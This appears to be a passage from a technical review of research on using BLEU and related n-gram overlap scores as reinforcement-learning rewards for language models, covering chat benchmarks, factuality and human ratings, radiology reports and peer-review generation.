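The language model GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers in all four benchmarks, so any stylistic preference it has would affect the scores. A preference for longer answers alone can't explain BLEU's lead over one pass of supervised training, because the larger Qwen model's answers averaged 686 tokens with BLEU and 947 after the supervised pass. Formatting could have helped, since 71% of the BLEU-trained model's answers used headings, bold type or similar markup, compared with 48% for the supervised model. The share was 91% for the model trained with a reward model.

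### Factual accuracy and human ratings

Chang and colleagues also used VeriScore to measure how factual the larger Qwen model's answers were. VeriScore splits an answer into separate claims and looks for supporting evidence in web search results. Its F1 score combines the share of claims that are supported with a measure of whether the answer contains enough supported claims.

| Questions | Supervised | Reward model | BLEU reward |
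|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA (current facts) | 45.0 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 81.6 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| AskHistorians (history) | 51.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 |

The BLEU-trained model had the largest share of supported claims on all three sets. On FreshQA, 63.9% of its claims were supported, compared with 56.0% for the model trained with the reward model. The BLEU-trained model's answers there were also about half as long. Chang and colleagues did not include the longer supervised training in this comparison.

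VeriScore checks individual claims, not whether the answer is right, so a wrong answer can score well if it includes enough safe background facts. When asked the age of the oldest living person, all three models named Kane Tanaka, who died in 2022. The BLEU-trained model also gave a wrong birth date and wrote that Tanaka was still alive in October 2023. It added that Tanaka had lived through both world wars and seen many social changes. VeriScore extracted 19 claims from this answer and rejected only three. It rejected the claim that Tanaka "has lived through the Great Depression", although it had accepted nearly the same sentence a few lines earlier.

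The human evaluation compared the BLEU-trained model only with the one trained on the reward model. Two of the paper's authors each judged 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which answer. One judge rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other judge did so in 52.5%. Chang and colleagues conclude that the two models are about equally good.

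However, these percentages count every tie in BLEU's favour, so the reward model's answer won outright in the remaining 39 of the first annotator's judgements and 57 of the second's, or 96 of 240. Both annotators stated a preference on 63 pairs, so at least one called a tie on each of the other 57. That leaves at most 87 outright wins for BLEU. The reward model was therefore ahead, by a margin that depends on how many pairs both annotators called ties.

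On the 63 pairs where both had a preference, their Cohen's kappa was 0.34, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study is too small, and the disagreement too great, to establish that the two models are equally good. But it suggests that training on BLEU had not caused the collapse in readability seen in the ROUGE-trained summarisers.

After training on BLEU, the larger Qwen model began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!" and the smaller one 52%. Fewer than 1% of the references contain the word, so matching them can't explain this. Because training on the reward model had a similar effect with "Sure!", Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a slight tendency that the Qwen models already had.

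### What changed since 2016

Google's 2016 experiment with GLEU raised BLEU without improving human ratings. The chat experiments differ from it in many ways, and Chang and colleagues tested only some of these differences, using the larger Qwen model and 1,000 prompts instead of 5,000.

The choice of prompts made a large difference. The benchmark average was 45.3 after training on the hardest prompts, 40.7 on random ones and 33.4 on the easiest. The last figure is slightly below the starting model's 34.3, although the paper describes an improvement in every case. Results with the reward model depended less on the choice of prompts.

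One sample answer suggests why hard prompts helped. When asked for headlines about a new source of bio-energy, the untrained Qwen model wrote a programming exercise about baskets of fruit, with some Korean mixed in. A low BLEU score on such a prompt often means the model has not answered at all. Separating answers from non-answers with BLEU is easy, and much simpler than choosing between two good translations. The model could already respond to requests some of the time, and BLEU training probably made it do so more often. This would also fit the translation experiments in a new domain, where BLEU training helped far more than on familiar data.

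The choice of references also affected the average score. The original Tulu 3 references gave 45.3, and five references per prompt gave 44.2. Single references written by Claude gave 42.4, and those written by the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B gave 41.9. With Gemini's references the average was only 34.6, so the model hardly improved overall. Its score rose by ten points on one benchmark and fell by six on another.

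Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, but the model could write at most 512 during training. Even a 512-token answer would lose about a quarter of its score to the brevity penalty. Length may therefore explain the poor result better than quality.

BLEU's agreement with users only weakly predicted which references would work best in training. Across the five models that supplied references, the correlation between agreement and the final benchmark average was 0.34. Chang and colleagues call this moderately strong, but with five points it could easily be chance. Combining BLEU with the reward model gave better agreement than either alone, but training on the combination gave 43.9, below the 45.3 for BLEU alone. A mixture did help in literary translation, where *Better Literary Translation* reports a quality score of 64.48 with its learned reward, 65.49 with BLEU and 67.25 with both. Doubling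 BLEU's weight lowered the combined score to 66.80.

The evidence on how capable a starting model has to be is only indirect. The Llama model had seen little or no chat data, so Chang and colleagues first gave it a supervised pass through all 50,000 prompts. BLEU training then added 3.1 points, compared with 10.3 for the larger Qwen model, but the models differ in too many ways for this comparison to establish a minimum.

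The length of the answers probably helped, though nobody has tested its effect directly. If each 4-gram had an independent 2% chance of matching, 87% of ten-word sentences would have no match, compared with 2% of 200-word answers. Long answers would therefore rarely get the zeros that make BLEU erratic on short texts. Chang and colleagues also smoothed the scores, but did not compare smoothed with unsmoothed BLEU. Smoothing may have made little difference on answers this long.

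The chat experiments did not test longer training either. Every main run stopped after one pass, and using five times as many hard prompts brought no further gain (44.6, compared with 45.3). The runs may have stopped before a decline like the one in the best-of-N tests with ROUGE.

### A second test and a successor

In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with 10,000 prompts and references from GPT-4o-mini. They also trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO. The averages below cover five benchmarks. The last column shows IFEval, which uses programs rather than a language model's judgement to check whether answers follow instructions such as a word limit.

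| Training | 3B model, average | 7B model, average | 7B model, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 9.6 | 11.6 | 24.7 |
| Random reward | 11.0 | 12.6 | 28.3 |
| BLEU reward | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.5 |
| Supervised | 26.7 | 36.3 | 42.3 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 43.2 |
| Keywords and style checks | 31.1 | 39.8 | 47.8 |

BLEU again did far better than random rewards, including on IFEval, but this time it was well behind both supervised training and the reward model. This is possibly because Jiang and colleagues chose their prompts at random, which had also lowered BLEU's results by several points in the earlier study. They also used different references and a different reward model. They had developed the method in the last row and used BLEU as a baseline, so they had less reason to look for the settings that suit BLEU best.

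They argue that BLEU is a noisy reward because it gives no special weight to the content that people care about. Their own reward still compares the answer with a reference, but a language model first picks out keywords for each point that a good answer should cover. These make up about 15% of the reference. For each point, the reward finds the longest sequence of keywords that appears in the same order in both texts and divides its length by the larger of the two keyword counts:

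$$r_{\text{content}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\text{length of longest common sequence for point } m}{\max\left(\text{keywords in reference},\ \text{keywords in output}\right)},$$

where $M$ is the number of points. This is ROUGE-L's matching with GLEU's denominator, applied only to the words that matter. Common words such as "the" no longer earn credit, and repeating a keyword lowers the score. With three references, the reward uses the best match for each point. A second part of the reward runs short programs that check features such as length and formatting. The gain over BLEU suggests that references can be a useful source of rewards even when plain n-gram overlap makes poor use of them. But the style checks contributed as well, so the gain doesn't measure the value of keywords alone.

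Another successor uses n-gram overlap in a setting where the results of the earlier agreement study suggest it is unsuitable. *LambdaPO* (2026) adds the ROUGE-L F1 score between a model's reasoning and a reference solution to the usual reward for a correct final answer. This is meant to distinguish solutions that fail at the last step from nonsense. But a valid solution that takes a different approach may score low because it shares little wording with the reference.

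### Radiology reports

As with the budget sentences, BLEU can give a high score to a chest X-ray report that means the opposite of the reference. If the reference is "there is no pleural effusion or pneumothorax", replacing "no" with "a" still gives a BLEU of 0.49. Chest X-ray reports otherwise seem to suit n-gram rewards, because radiologists use many standard phrases and their ratings are expensive.

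In *REVA-PO*, Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026) nevertheless obtained good results with BLEU as a GRPO reward. They first gave their model supervised training on X-rays and reports, with help from a separate disease classifier. They measured clinical accuracy with CheXpert F1, which compares the diseases that a program identifies in the generated and reference reports, and RadGraph F1, which compares anatomical structures, findings and the relationships between them.

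| Training | BLEU | CheXpert F1 | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.118 | 0.474 | 0.220 |
| BLEU reward, full method | 0.143 | 0.506 | 0.246 |
| BLEU reward, fixed KL penalty | 0.138 | 0.484 | 0.239 |
| BLEU reward, no KL penalty | 0.132 | 0.463 | 0.235 |

The full method improved both clinical scores, which is better evidence than a rise in BLEU alone. But RadGraph also guided the training, because Guo and colleagues periodically returned the model to its best version so far, which they chose partly by its RadGraph score. Without these returns, CheXpert F1 was 0.481 and RadGraph F1 was 0.241, both still above their values before reinforcement learning.

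The full method also varies the KL penalty between reports, loosening it on above-average reports that the earlier model was unsure about and tightening it on below-average ones. Without any penalty, the reward fell towards zero during training. In that run, BLEU and RadGraph F1 were above their starting values but CheXpert F1 was below its starting value, so a higher BLEU score did not guarantee that the model identified diseases more accurately. All three metrics are automatic comparisons with a reference and do not measure whether a radiologist would approve of the report.

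*SDR* (Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and colleagues, 2026) does not use n-grams. It argues that the findings in a report can come in any order, so its reward turns each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compares the two reports as unordered sets. One version averages the distance from each sentence to its nearest match in the other report. Another uses only the worst-matched sentence, so a single invented or missing finding can lower the score.

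On one dataset, three models averaged a RadGraph F1 of 0.219 with the worst-match reward, up from 0.202 with supervised training alone. Gulluk and colleagues did not train a model on BLEU for comparison. BLEU already tolerates a good deal of reordering, so the main advantage of comparing meanings is more likely that it gives credit for paraphrases.

### Peer review

Reviews of scientific papers have much less standard wording, and two good reviewers may raise different objections. Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, considered n-gram metrics too superficial to use as a reward. They trained a reviewing model with POLAR, a learned reward that compares the model's review with a human one, and added rewards for format, literature searches and genuine citations. They still reported BLEU and ROUGE, so we can see what those scores would have favoured. The reranker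 in the last column is a separate model that measures similarity of meaning and was not used in training.

| Model | BLEU | ROUGE-2 | POLAR | Reranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, before training | 0.018 | 0.076 | −2.36 | 0.795 |
| The same model after training | 0.012 | 0.069 | −0.91 | 0.903 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.008 | 0.055 | −2.05 | 0.948 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.010 | 0.054 | −3.67 | 0.769 |
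| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.011 | 0.051 | −4.26 | 0.588 |

Su and colleagues find it implausible that the untrained Qwen model beats the larger commercial models, and they blame the n-gram scores. But POLAR and the reranker rank only GPT-5.2 above Qwen, so Qwen's lead over Claude and Gemini is not specific to BLEU and ROUGE.

The effect of training is stronger evidence against BLEU. Training raised both measures of meaning but lowered BLEU by about a third and ROUGE-2 by about a tenth, so a reward based on either would on average have favoured the untrained model's reviews. The BLEU scores are also so low that, as on short texts, a few stock phrases could determine a GRPO update. Su and colleagues did not train a model on BLEU, so they did not test how badly it would do as a reward for peer review.
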